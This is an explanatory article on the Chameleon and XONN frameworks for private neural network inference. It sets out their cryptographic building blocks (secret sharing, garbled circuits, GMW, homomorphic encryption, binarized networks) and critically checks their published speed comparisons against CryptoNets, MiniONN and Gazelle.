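# Chameleon and XONN: Farinaz Koushanfar's frameworks for private neural network inference

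## What is private inference, and why was it slow?

Private inference means running one party's neural network on another party's data without showing the data to the network's owner or the network's parameters to the data's owner. Suppose a clinic wants to check a photograph of a patient's retina for diabetic retinopathy, and a company has trained a network that can detect it. Privacy law stops the clinic from sending out the photograph. The company won't send out the network because it was expensive to train and the company charges for each prediction.

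The company has other reasons not to give clients its model. Liu, Juuti and colleagues, in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations*, point out that a model on clients' machines is hard to update and can reveal information about the patients whose records it was trained on. Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan (2018), in *GAZELLE*, add that the model's owner may not want to see the clients' data, because of the legal liability if someone steals it. Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) had already posed the problem for a hospital that wants a cloud service to predict a patient's risk of readmission but may not reveal the patient's file.

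After a private inference, the client has its prediction and the server has learned nothing about the input. But the protocol of Liu and colleagues does not hide the size of each layer, and a client who sends enough queries can in principle rebuild a near-copy of the model from the answers alone. Encrypting the computation does not prevent this, because the client is supposed to receive the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the server limit how often each client may send queries.

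Farinaz Koushanfar's group at the University of California San Diego produced two frameworks for private inference, both with M. Sadegh Riazi as first author. *Chameleon* (Riazi, Weinert and colleagues, 2018) appeared at the AsiaCCS conference in Incheon in June 2018. Riazi, Koushanfar and Ebrahim Songhori wrote it with Christian Weinert, Oleksandr Tkachenko and Thomas Schneider of TU Darmstadt in Germany. *XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019) appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in Santa Clara in August 2019. Its co-authors included Mohammad Samragh, also at San Diego, and Hao Chen, Kim Laine and Kristin Lauter of Microsoft Research. *XONN* calls the task oblivious inference.

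Laine and Lauter had already co-written *CryptoNets* with Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), which showed that a cloud service could run a neural network on encrypted images. CryptoNets became the system that later work tried to outperform, and both of Riazi's teams measured their work against it.

Both frameworks offer their basic guarantee against semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. In their survey *Deep Learning on Private Data*, Riazi, Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019) describe this model as a stepping stone to security against malicious parties, who may break the rules at any point. The semi-honest model is a reasonable fit for a clinic and a company that have a contract with each other, but a poor one if an attacker has taken over the server.

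### Arithmetic on shares

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts, one per party, that add up to it modulo a power of two. With 8-bit numbers, for example, sums wrap around at 256. If the client's secret is 7, the client might draw 200 at random, keep it, and send the server 63. The two shares add up to 263, which wraps around to 7. The server can't learn anything about the secret from 63 alone, because the client was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 255, whatever the secret was.

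Suppose the parties also share a second secret, 9, split into 77 (client) and 188 (server). To add the secrets, each party adds its own two shares. The client gets 277, which wraps to 21, and the server gets 251. These sum to 272, which wraps to 16, the sum of 7 and 9. Neither party has to send a message to do this addition, or to multiply a shared number by a constant that both know.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder, because the product contains cross terms, one party's share times the other's, that neither can compute alone. The usual remedy is a multiplication triple: random numbers a and b and their product c, all of which the parties hold only as shares. Say a = 4, b = 2 and c = 8. The parties reveal to each other the differences 7 − 4 = 3 and 9 − 2 = 7. These give nothing away, since neither party knows a or b. The product of the secrets is then

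3 × 7 + 7 × a + 3 × b + c = 21 + 28 + 6 + 8 = 63.

Every term in that line is either public or a shared number times a public one, so each party can compute its share of the result alone. Each multiplication requires one round of messages and one fresh triple.

The triples do not depend on the secrets, so the parties can prepare them in advance. The protocol therefore has an offline phase, for work the parties can do before the input is known, and an online phase, for work that requires the input. Preparing triples itself takes a lot of work, and Chameleon uses a third-party helper to do it.

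### Oblivious transfer, garbled circuits and GMW

One common way to make triples without a helper is oblivious transfer. A sender holds two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Each transfer originally required slow public-key cryptography, but later techniques use a few public-key operations to set up a very large number of transfers, which then run on fast symmetric encryption. Riazi and colleagues, who were proposing a replacement, still judged oblivious transfer impractical for computations that use it heavily.

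Oblivious transfer is also part of garbled circuits, Andrew Yao's method from the 1980s for computing any function on two parties' private inputs. The parties first write the function as a circuit of AND and XOR gates. One party, the garbler, draws two random 128-bit labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, the garbler encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels, shuffles the four rows, and sends the table to the other party, the evaluator. The garbler also sends the labels for its own input bits, and the evaluator gets the labels for its own bits by oblivious transfer. With one label for each input wire, the evaluator can decrypt exactly one row of each table, which gives it a label for the next gate. The evaluator works through the circuit this way without learning the intermediate bits, and at the end the garbler discloses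 what the output labels stand for.

The number of message rounds stays constant however deep the circuit is. The volume of data is the trouble. Classical constructions took four ciphertexts per gate. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, got this down to two while keeping XOR gates free, meaning that an XOR gate needs no table at all. An AND gate therefore costs 2 × 128 = 256 bits of traffic, and this is the price that applies to Chameleon. (Rosulek and Roy, in *Three Halves Make a Whole?*, later lowered it to 1.5 × 128 + 5, or 197 bits.)

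Multiplication is very slow because the number of AND gates it needs grows with the square of the bit length. The schoolbook method combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256 AND gates before any addition, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 1,024.

The Goldreich-Micali-Wigderson protocol, or GMW, also evaluates a Boolean circuit, but the parties hold each wire's bit as two shares whose XOR is the true value. XOR gates again need no communication. For each AND gate, the parties use up a one-bit multiplication triple and each sends the other two bits, so the online traffic is 4 bits, compared with 256 for a garbled circuit. But they cannot evaluate a gate until they have its inputs, so they need a round of messages for each layer of AND gates. On a link with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, twenty layers take at least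 a second, however little data the parties send.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The client encrypts its input, the server computes on the ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the result. In the simplest kind, called additive, the server can add two ciphertexts or multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows. These two operations are enough to compute a weighted sum of the client's inputs using the server's own weights.

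Multiplying two ciphertexts requires a stronger scheme. In leveled homomorphic encryption, each ciphertext contains noise that grows with every multiplication, and after too many multiplications the result is wrong. Designers must set the maximum number of consecutive multiplications in advance, and a higher maximum makes the ciphertexts larger. Fully homomorphic encryption removes the limit but is slower still.

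Homomorphic encryption reduces communication but requires more computing time on the server. Balla (2025), in *SecONNds*, compares the online traffic for multiplying a client's vector of N numbers by a server's N × N matrix. The traffic grows with 128 × N² for garbled circuits, with N² for GMW, and only with N for homomorphic encryption, which sends only the encrypted input and output over the network. For N = 1,000, the three terms are 128 million, 1 million and 1,000. The real gap is narrower because these terms leave out constant factors and a ciphertext is much larger than the number it encrypts.

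### Why a neural network suits none of them

A neural network alternates between linear and nonlinear steps. In a linear step, such as a fully connected or convolutional layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the step can be computed as a matrix product. The nonlinear step that follows is most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Some networks also use max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small group. The nonlinear steps are necessary because without them any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

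Juvekar and colleagues note that the work in the linear layers grows with the square of the input size, while the work in the nonlinear layers grows only in proportion to it. A small network for reading handwritten digits, used to test Chameleon, has a layer with 980 inputs and 100 outputs, which requires 98,000 multiplications followed by 100 ReLUs. In a garbled circuit with 16-bit numbers, the first stage of schoolbook multiplication alone would need about 800 megabytes of tables for this layer. The ReLUs would need far less, at 15 AND gates each, because the sign bit only has to switch the other 15 bits off or let them through.

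With additive shares, by contrast, the 98,000 multiplications are ordinary arithmetic, given enough triples. The hard part is ReLU, which depends on whether a number is negative, and neither party can tell that from its own share. Homomorphic encryption also has trouble with ReLU, because it supports only addition and multiplication, which can compute polynomials, and ReLU is not a polynomial.

So most designers combined tools, using one for the matrix products and another for the comparisons. The parties must then convert their hidden values from one form to the other and back at every layer, and Riazi and colleagues stress in the XONN paper that the number of message rounds grows with the depth of the network. Depth also contributes a lot to a network's accuracy. XONN instead changes the network itself, using a binarized one whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1.

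Secure comparisons can also still be slow, even though they need few gates. When Balla timed three later mixed systems on the same image-recognition network, comparisons took 61 to 76 percent of the running time but only 7 to 8 percent of the traffic.

### The rivals and the yardsticks

Three earlier systems recur in the speed claims of the two frameworks:

- CryptoNets uses leveled homomorphic encryption for everything, and replaces ReLU with squaring, so the network's owner has to train it with that substitute.
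- MiniONN, by Liu and colleagues, takes an existing network without retraining. It uses additive shares for the linear steps, with homomorphic encryption in the offline phase to prepare them, and garbled circuits for steps like ReLU.
- Gazelle, by Juvekar and colleagues, applies additive homomorphic encryption directly to the linear layers and garbled circuits to the nonlinear ones.

A comparison of such systems should specify whether a speed-up refers to the online phase or to the total, because a system with a long offline phase can have a very short online time. It should also specify whether the figure is latency, the wait for one prediction, or throughput, the number of predictions per hour. CryptoNets is the extreme case, because a clinic with one image waits as long as a client with a full batch of thousands. With full batches, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues report about 59,000 predictions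 an hour on a single PC.

Performance also depends on the network between the parties. Researchers usually test on a fast local network (LAN) and sometimes on a slower link with more delay, like the internet (WAN). Protocols with many rounds of communication perform much better on a LAN. In the preprint of the Chameleon paper, Riazi, Songhori and colleagues (2018) used a gigabit network for the LAN and a 100-megabit-per-second link with a 100-millisecond round trip for the WAN.

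Most of the published comparisons use two collections of small images. MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Identifying the digits is easy, and the small network with the 980-input layer gets about 99 percent right. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes and needs a bigger network. Riazi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has seven convolutional layers, compared with one in their MNIST network, and still gets only about 82 percent right. Neither collection is much like a retinal scan, so they are better for ranking protocols than for predicting how long a clinic would wait.

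## How does Chameleon work, and do its speed claims hold?

Chameleon gets its name from changing protocol from one step of the network to the next. The parties compute matrix products on additive shares and use GMW or a garbled circuit for any step that depends on individual bits, such as ReLU. The three protocols and the conversions between them come from ABY, a framework that Schneider published in 2015 with Daniel Demmler and Michael Zohner.

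### One image through the MNIST network

The client starts with a picture of a digit and the server with the trained weights. In the MNIST network of Riazi and colleagues, they then go through these steps:

1. The client splits every pixel into two additive shares and sends one of them to the server.
2. The parties compute a convolutional layer on the shares. Five filters of 5 × 5 weights move across the picture two pixels at a time and produce 980 numbers, each a weighted sum of 25 pixels.
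3. The parties convert the 980 numbers from additive shares to shared bits, apply ReLU in GMW, and convert the results back.
4. A matrix product on additive shares turns the 980 numbers into 100, and the parties apply ReLU to these in the same way.
5. A last matrix product gives ten scores, one for each digit.
6. The parties convert the scores into labels for a garbled circuit, which picks out the largest, and the client learns the digit.

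This comes to 123,500 multiplications but only 1,080 ReLUs. The low proportion of ReLUs matters because conversions are slow. The parties convert additive shares to bits by feeding both shares into an addition circuit, and they convert back using oblivious transfer. In the benchmarks of Riazi and colleagues, converting 1,000 32-bit numbers into garbled form took 12.9 milliseconds online, while multiplying 1,000 pairs of shared numbers took 0.13 milliseconds. Converting is still worthwhile, because 1,000 multiplications inside ABY's garbled circuits took 112 milliseconds.

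ReLU suits GMW because the sign bit acts on all the other bits at once, so the parties need only one layer of AND gates. Finding the largest of ten scores takes a tree of comparisons four levels deep, and each level needs the results of the one before. Riazi and colleagues use a garbled circuit for this step because its number of rounds does not grow with depth.

On a WAN, where each round of communication takes a tenth of a second in Chameleon's tests, Chameleon replaces GMW with garbled circuits throughout. This raises the traffic for one image from 10.5 to 12.9 megabytes. The whole increase is in the offline phase, because the garbler can send its tables before the client has an image to classify.

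Other researchers disagreed about whether GMW is worth having. Juvekar and colleagues, whose Gazelle uses garbled circuits, thought it would be interesting to try GMW on a LAN, to reduce traffic while adding some latency. The developers of EzPC, a compiler that runs on top of ABY, left GMW out because they found ABY's garbled circuits faster for every operation on bits. The Chameleon paper's benchmarks support that finding for comparisons. Counting both phases, ABY took 14.5 milliseconds to do 1,000 comparisons with garbled circuits and 19.0 with GMW. Chameleon's version of GMW took 3.9, because a third party had prepared the triples. But for multiplexers, the switches that make up a ReLU, ABY was already much faster with GMW, taking 1.7 milliseconds compared with 14.4 for garbled circuits. Chameleon took 2.2, so using a third party reduced traffic here but didn't save time.

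### What Chameleon added to ABY

Chameleon's largest change to ABY is the addition of a semi-honest third party, which generates multiplication triples and the random material for oblivious transfers during the offline phase. In ABY, the client and the server make the triples themselves by oblivious transfer. Only the client and the server take part in Chameleon's online phase.

Chameleon also handles signed fixed-point numbers, which neural networks need because their weights are mostly small positive or negative fractions. The parties use the upper half of the range to represent negative numbers, so that modulo 16, for example, 15 means −1. Multiplying fractions produces extra digits. In decimal terms, 1.50 × 2.25 is 3.3750, and the parties have to cut the result back to two places before the next multiplication. This takes no extra work when they hold the number as bits, but it does when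 they hold it as additive shares. Riazi and colleagues therefore convert to bits after each multiplication layer, which adds almost no work in a neural network because the ReLU that follows needs the bits anyway. SecureML, an earlier system by Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang, has each party truncate its own share instead, which avoids the conversion but can make the last bit wrong.

In the preprint, Riazi and colleagues listed a third improvement, support for sequential circuits. A sequential circuit reuses the same gates over many steps, so its description stays short even for a long computation. The preprint took its garbling engine from TinyGarble, an earlier framework by Songhori and others that had this feature. The AsiaCCS version uses ABY's engine and no longer lists sequential circuits among the contributions. The neural-network timings are the same in both versions, so the speed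 claims do not depend on the feature.

The last addition is a faster way to compute dot products, the weighted sums that make up every matrix product.

### Multiplying with the helper's masks

The method starts from a protocol that Wenliang Du and Mikhail Atallah published in 2001. Suppose the server holds a number x and the client a number y, and they want additive shares of the product. The helper draws two random masks and sends a₀ to the server and a₁ to the client. The server sends x + a₀ to the client, and the client sends y + a₁ to the server. Each of the three can now compute a share:

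- server: −a₀ × (y + a₁)
- client: y × (x + a₀)
- helper: a₀ × a₁

When we add these up, the terms a₀y and a₀a₁ cancel and only xy remains.

For example, if x = 3, y = 5, a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 9, and numbers wrap around at 16, the server sends 3 + 7 = 10 and the client sends 5 + 9 = 14. The server's share is −7 × 14 = −98, which wraps to 14. The client's is 5 × 10 = 50, which wraps to 2, and the helper's is 7 × 9 = 63, which wraps to 15. The shares add up to 31, which wraps to 15, the product of 3 and 5.

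The original protocol leaves the helper holding a share, so the helper has to stay for the rest of the computation. Sharemind, an earlier framework that used the protocol, kept all three machines online for this reason. But the helper's share depends only on the masks, which the helper has from the start. Riazi and colleagues have the helper split this share in advance between the server and the client, so the helper is no longer needed. If the helper's share is 15, for example, the server might get 4 and the client 11. The server then ends up with 14 + 4 = 18, which wraps to 2, and the client with 2 + 11 = 13. These two shares add up to 15.

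In a neural network, the server knows its weight, but after the first layer the server and client each hold one share of the activation. The server can multiply the weight by its own share without the client, so the parties need the protocol only for the client's share. Multiplication triples would require the server to split its weight into shares first, which takes another round and twice the online traffic. Riazi and colleagues also write that the offline traffic falls by a factor of three, but the bit counts in their table (three numbers for a triple, two for this method) give a factor of 1.5.

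For a dot product, the helper adds up its shares before splitting them. Suppose the parties also need 2 × 6, with masks 5 and 2. The server sends 7 and the client sends 8. The server's share is then 8, and the client's and helper's shares are both 10. Over both products, the server's shares sum to 6, the client's to 12 and the helper's to 9 (all modulo 16). The helper can split the 9 once, say into 3 and 6, which brings the server's total to 9 and the client's to 18. These add up to 27, which equals 15 + 12.

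The helper sends each party a 256-bit seed, from which the party generates its masks with a pseudorandom generator. For a layer with 980 inputs and 100 outputs, one party's masks would take up 784 kilobytes at 64 bits each. With seeds, the helper needs to send only the seed and 800 bytes, which is one 64-bit number for each of the layer's 100 dot products. The online messages don't shrink, because each party still sends one masked number for every multiplication.

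The published measurements do not show the full offline saving. Riazi and colleagues test the dot product with a support vector machine, a classifier that computes one weighted sum and checks its sign. Offline traffic rose from 3.9 kilobytes for 100 inputs to 11.1 for 1,000, although it should hardly change with the length of the sum. The increase is 8 bytes per additional input, the same as for each separate 32-bit multiplication in their benchmark. They do not explain it. The test was still fast, taking 11.4 milliseconds for 1,000 inputs.

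Chameleon still needs triples for the AND gates in GMW and for multiplying two numbers that are both shared. The helper uses seeds for these too, sending one party only a seed and the other a seed and one correction per triple. A 64-bit triple therefore takes 64 bits of traffic, against 20,544 bits in ABY, which is the source of the claim that Chameleon needs up to 321 times less offline communication. ABY has no helper, so most of this factor comes from trusting a third party to generate the random numbers. The saving in time is much smaller. For 1,000 multiplications of 32-bit numbers, the offline phase took 4.2 milliseconds instead of 10.5.

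### What the helper could do

The same example shows why the helper must not collude with either party. The server has received 14 from the client. If the helper tells the server that the client's mask was 9, the server can subtract it to get the client's secret number, 5. In the neural network, that number would be the client's share of an activation. The server already holds the other share, so it could recover the activation and, at the first layer, the picture itself. A client that learned the server's mask could compute 10 − 7 = 3 and recover a weight. With all the masks, it could copy the whole model.

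The helper could also do this alone if it could read the messages between the client and the server, because it knows every mask, so the parties encrypt those messages. They also encrypt the helper's messages so that neither party can intercept the other's mask. If everyone follows the protocol, the helper learns nothing about the inputs or the weights, but it must know the number and length of the dot products, which reveals something about the shape of the network.

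Riazi and colleagues state the assumption in their security theorem: an attacker may passively control the client or the server but not both, and neither of them colludes with the helper. They offer several ways to set up a helper:

- a separate machine run by another organisation
- several parties who jointly compute the random numbers, so that no single one knows the masks
- trusted hardware, such as a smartcard, a hardware security module or Intel's SGX, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer

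They used a separate machine in their experiments, so the reported times don't measure the speed of the other two options. With trusted hardware, the clinic and the company would not have to find a third organisation, but both would have to trust the manufacturer. A year later, in the XONN paper, Riazi and colleagues listed not needing a secondary server as a desirable property and marked Chameleon as lacking it.

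### Chameleon's times

Riazi and colleagues ran the tests on desktop machines with Intel Core i7 processors. On a gigabit LAN, classifying one MNIST image took 2.24 seconds, of which 1.25 were offline and 0.99 online. On the WAN it took 6.88 seconds, 4.03 of them offline. Classifying one 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image took 52.67 seconds on the LAN and required 2.65 gigabytes of traffic.

Processing images in batches helps on a LAN. With 100 MNIST images at once, the time fell to 0.18 seconds per image, or 20,000 images an hour. The traffic stayed at 10.5 megabytes per image, so a batch of 100 took 153 seconds on the WAN, or about 2,300 images an hour.

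The most direct MNIST comparison is with DeepSecure, an earlier system from Koushanfar's group that uses only garbled circuits, because both systems ran the same network. DeepSecure took 9.67 seconds and sent 791 megabytes, so Chameleon was 4.3 times faster and sent 75 times less data. The comparisons with CryptoNets and MiniONN in the Chameleon paper's abstract should be read more cautiously.

### The 133-fold gain over CryptoNets

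CryptoNets takes 297.5 seconds to classify one MNIST image, 133 times Chameleon's 2.24 seconds. Single-image latency is the comparison that suits CryptoNets least. Riazi and colleagues themselves report that CryptoNets can classify 51,739 images an hour with full batches. That is 2.6 times Chameleon's rate on a LAN and over twenty times its rate on the WAN, although the CryptoNets figure leaves out the time to send the data.

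The two CryptoNets figures come from different versions of that work. In an earlier technical report, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues reported more than 51,000 images an hour, based on a batch of 8,192 images in 570 seconds. Processing the same batch every 297.5 seconds would give about 99,000 an hour, more than they report in either version. At the published rate of around 59,000 an hour, CryptoNets has about three times Chameleon's throughput on a LAN.

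Few clients could use CryptoNets' throughput because, as Liu and colleagues point out, all the images in a batch must come from the same client. If Chameleon kept up its 0.18 seconds per image, it would classify about 1,650 images in the time CryptoNets needs for a batch of any size, so a clinic with one photograph or a few hundred would get its answers sooner from Chameleon. CryptoNets sends less data once a batch exceeds about 35 images, because it sends 372 megabytes per batch while Chameleon sends 10.5 megabytes per image. With a full batch of 8,192, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues got CryptoNets' traffic down to about 74 kilobytes per image.

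CryptoNets also needs no helper, but it restricts the network to squaring as its activation function and to numbers of 5 to 10 bits, compared with 64 in Chameleon. These restrictions do little harm on MNIST, where both systems get about 99 percent right, but Riazi and colleagues warn that low precision could reduce accuracy on other data.

### The 4.2-fold gain over MiniONN

The comparison with MiniONN is weaker. MiniONN's time of 9.32 seconds is for a larger network, with two convolutional layers and max-pooling. This network needs about 667,000 multiplications and 10,340 ReLUs, based on the layer sizes that Liu and colleagues give. Chameleon's network needs 5.4 times fewer multiplications and almost ten times fewer ReLUs, so the difference between the networks could account for the whole 4.2-fold speedup.

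Riazi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the systems in their table ran different networks. They argue that the comparison is fair because accuracy and performance are what matter, and Chameleon and MiniONN both reach 99 percent accuracy. Clients do care about accuracy and speed rather than the network's design, but MiniONN could have used a smaller network too. Liu and colleagues estimated that halving the width of MiniONN's network would cut its online time from 5.7 to 2.9 seconds and still give 98.96 percent accuracy. Chameleon, at 0.99 seconds online, would then be about three times faster instead of almost six.

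In the XONN paper, Riazi and colleagues compare Chameleon and MiniONN on what they class as the same small architecture. MiniONN takes 1.28 seconds and Chameleon takes 2.24. This comparison is not fair either, because Liu and colleagues ran the MiniONN test on the network from CryptoNets, which uses squaring as its activation function. Squaring a shared number takes one multiplication and no comparison, so MiniONN had less to compute.

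| System | MNIST network | Activation | Offline + online (s) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | one convolutional layer | ReLU | 1.25 + 0.99 | 10.5 |
| MiniONN | one convolutional layer | squaring | 0.88 + 0.40 | 47.6 |
| MiniONN | two convolutional layers, max-pooling | ReLU | 3.58 + 5.74 | 657.5 |

In these runs, the two systems never use the same MNIST network with the same activation function, so the results cannot show which system is faster on MNIST.

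CIFAR-10 gives a much better test, because Riazi and colleagues copied MiniONN's architecture, including its ReLUs. MiniONN took 544 seconds and Chameleon took 52.67, which makes Chameleon 10.3 times faster. Liu and colleagues ran MiniONN on somewhat slower Core i5 processors, but that difference is hardly enough to explain a gap this large. The abstract therefore quotes the smaller and less reliable of the two gains over MiniONN.

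Most of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from the offline phase, which took 472 seconds in MiniONN and 23 in Chameleon, a factor of about 20. The online phase fell from 72 seconds to 29.7, a factor of 2.4. MiniONN's client and server prepare their random material themselves with homomorphic encryption, whereas Chameleon's parties receive it from the helper. EzPC, which runs on ABY and has no helper, took 265.6 seconds on the same neural network, five times as long as Chameleon, and sent 40.6 gigabytes, 15 times as much data. If the clinic and the company could not agree on a helper, they would lose much of Chameleon's advantage.

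## How does XONN work, and do its speed claims hold?

XONN needs no third party. After the first layer, the client and the server run the rest of the neural network inside one garbled circuit. Riazi and colleagues avoid the overhead of multiplying inside the circuit by training a binarized network, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1.

### Counting instead of multiplying

The product of two such numbers is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The dot product of two lists of n numbers is therefore the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. If p positions match, then n − p do not, and the result is

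p − (n − p) = 2p − n.

For example, (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1, +1) match in the first and last positions, so p = 2 and the dot product is 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. Multiplying the numbers out gives the same answer, 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

In the circuit, the bit 1 stands for +1 and the bit 0 for −1, so the two lists become 1011 and 1101. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two input bits are equal. The four XNOR gates give 1001, and the circuit counts the ones. XNOR is XOR with the output flipped, so it is also free in a garbled circuit.

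Counting the ones requires AND gates, because adders use them to compute carries. Boyar and Peralta (2008) proved that the minimum number of AND gates for counting the ones among n bits is n − H(n), where H(n) is the number of ones in the binary form of n. For four bits, that is 4 − 1 = 3. A long dot product therefore needs almost one AND gate per weight, whereas a single 16-bit multiplication needs at least 256.

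The published traffic fits this estimate. In the widest version of XONN's MNIST network with one convolutional layer, the largest layer has 2,880 inputs and 400 outputs. At 2,876 AND gates per output and 32 bytes per gate, its tables should take 36.8 megabytes, and Riazi and colleagues report 38.3 megabytes for the whole network. In *On the Application of Binary Neural Networks in Oblivious Inference*, Samragh, Hussain and colleagues (2021) attribute 2.16 of the 2.25 gigabytes of XONN's traffic for a CIFAR-10 network to the linear layers, where the counting happens.

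### The rest of the network

Many networks follow a linear layer with batch normalization, which multiplies each output x by a constant γ and adds a constant β. A binarized network then keeps only the sign of the result. Since γ is positive, γx + β has the same sign as x + β/γ, so the circuit only has to compare x with the threshold −β/γ. For example, if γ = 2 and β = −6, the threshold is 3, so an output of x = 0 falls below it and the activation is −1.

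Max-pooling is even simpler. If any number in a group is +1, the largest is +1, so the circuit computes the OR of the bits. A 2 × 2 window takes three OR gates, each of which requires as much computation and communication as an AND gate.

The first layer needs different treatment because its weights are binary but the client's pixels are not. Each product is either the pixel or its negative. A garbled circuit could choose between the two, but the work grows with the number of bits per pixel. Riazi and colleagues instead use oblivious transfer for this layer, in a step they call oblivious conditional addition.

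Suppose the pixels are 3 and 5, the server's weights are +1 and −1, and numbers wrap around at 16. The client draws two random masks, 7 and 4. For each pixel it prepares two messages, the pixel minus the mask and the negated pixel minus the mask:

- for the pixel 3, the messages are −4, which wraps to 12, and −10, which wraps to 6
- for the pixel 5, the messages are 1 and −9, which wraps to 7

The server uses its weights to pick the messages 12 and 7, which add up to 19 and wrap to 3. The client adds its masks and gets 11. The server's 3 and the client's 11 are additive shares of the answer, 3 − 5 = −2, because they add up to 14, which stands for −2. The client does not learn which messages the server picked, and the server sees only masked pixels.

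The garbled circuit then begins by adding the two shares. For a window of 25 eight-bit pixels, the formulas in the XONN paper give about 3,500 bits of traffic, compared with 53,000 if the circuit does the whole step. Riazi and colleagues report that their method is six times faster.

### Why depth adds no rounds

In Chameleon and Gazelle, the client and server must exchange messages at every layer. In XONN, the labels output by one layer go straight into the next, so the client can keep evaluating without requesting anything from the server. The server garbles each layer and sends the tables while the client is still evaluating earlier ones. A deeper network needs more tables but no more rounds of communication. The deepest network Riazi and colleagues tested has 21 layers, 17 of them convolutional.

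Working layer by layer also saves memory. For one CIFAR-10 network, the server would have needed 10.41 gigabytes to hold all the labels and tables at once. XONN discards labels once it has finished with them, and never needed more than 2 gigabytes.

### Buying back accuracy

Binarized networks are often less accurate than ordinary ones. One of XONN's CIFAR-10 networks, with nine convolutional layers, classifies only 67 percent of images correctly at its original width. To improve accuracy, Riazi and colleagues multiply the number of neurons or filters in every layer by a factor s and train the wider network. With s = 3, accuracy rises to 82 percent, but traffic rises from 0.39 to 3.40 gigabytes and the time for one image from 1.37 to 10.35 seconds. Both grow by much more than a factor of three because each layer has three times as many outputs and each output has three times as many inputs.

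They then trim the network. In an ordinary network, one can rank neurons by the size of their weights, but in a binarized network all the weights have the same size. XONN's algorithm instead measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in each neuron's output. It tries removing different numbers of the lowest-ranked neurons from each layer, and chooses the removal with the highest reward:

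reward = (reduction in circuit cost) / e^(loss of accuracy)

After each removal, the algorithm retrains the network for a while to recover some accuracy. It stops when accuracy falls below a set threshold. On the widened CIFAR-10 network, three steps cut the traffic from 3.38 to 2.60 gigabytes and the time from 7.59 to 5.79 seconds. Accuracy fell from 82.40 to 81.85 percent.

The starting time of 7.59 seconds conflicts with the 10.35 seconds that the same paper gives for the same untrimmed network. Riazi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Two years later, Samragh, Koushanfar and colleagues reported that XONN needed about 10 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes per CIFAR-10 image. If the slower figure is right, the trimmed network would take about 7.9 seconds rather than 5.79.

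### The comparison with Gazelle

The abstract of the XONN paper claims that XONN is up to 7 times faster than Gazelle, 93 times faster than MiniONN and 37 times faster than SecureML. Gazelle was the fastest earlier system, so it is the most important rival. Riazi and colleagues did not use Gazelle's times as published, but raised them first:

| Network | Gazelle, published (s) | Gazelle, raised (s) | XONN (s) | Traffic, Gazelle / XONN (MB) | Accuracy, Gazelle / XONN (%) |
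|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no convolutional layers | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.5 / 4.3 | 97.6 / 97.6 |
| MNIST, one convolutional layer | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 8.0 / 38.3 | 99.0 / 98.64 |
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | 0.81 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 70 / 32.1 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.9 | 15.48 | 5.79 | 1,236 / 2,599 | 81.61 / 81.85 |

They raised the times because Gazelle's code lacked a protection for the server. The noise in each ciphertext that Gazelle's server returns depends on the server's weights, so the client, who has the key, might learn something about them. Juvekar and colleagues themselves require that the ciphertext reveal nothing about the server's computation except the result. According to Riazi and colleagues, Juvekar's group proposed two ways to ensure this but included neither in the code they timed.

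One of the two is noise flooding, in which the server adds enough random noise to hide the part that would reveal information. This requires larger ciphertexts, and Riazi and colleagues estimate that it would make Gazelle's homomorphic encryption 3 to 3.6 times slower. Gazelle's developers told them that this encryption accounts for 22 percent of the total time on the largest MNIST network and 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The total would therefore rise to between 1.16 and 1.27 seconds on MNIST and between 15.48 and 16.25 seconds on CIFAR-10. Riazi and colleagues used the lower figure in both cases. They also left Gazelle's traffic unchanged, although larger ciphertexts would increase it.

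The adjustment seems fair, since XONN does give the server this protection, but it is an estimate and not a measurement. It also matters less than one might expect. On the largest MNIST network, XONN is 7.7 times faster than the raised figure and 5.4 times faster than the published one. On CIFAR-10, the ratios are 2.7 and 2.2. (With 7.9 seconds for XONN, they would be 2.0 and 1.6.)

On the smallest MNIST network, XONN is slower than Gazelle, taking 1.4 times as long as Gazelle's raised runtime and 4.3 times as long as its published one. This is partly because setting up the oblivious transfers takes about 0.07 seconds regardless of the network's size.

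With one convolutional layer, whether XONN is faster than Gazelle depends on the activation function Gazelle runs. The Gazelle time in the table is for a network with ReLU. Juvekar and colleagues also ran the CryptoNets network, which uses squaring, in 0.03 seconds. The XONN paper lists CryptoNets and MiniONN on that network, with 98.95 percent accuracy, but omits Gazelle's time for it. Even if noise flooding made Gazelle 3.6 times slower, it would take about 0.11 seconds, less than XONN's 0.16.

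### A different network for CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Gazelle, Chameleon and EzPC all ran MiniONN's network. XONN's 5.79 seconds is instead for the network with nine convolutional layers, which comes from Fitnet, a family of thin, deep designs. Riazi and colleagues mention this difference in the text but not in their comparison table. At its original width, the binarized Fitnet network needs 0.39 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 1.26 for the binarized MiniONN network.

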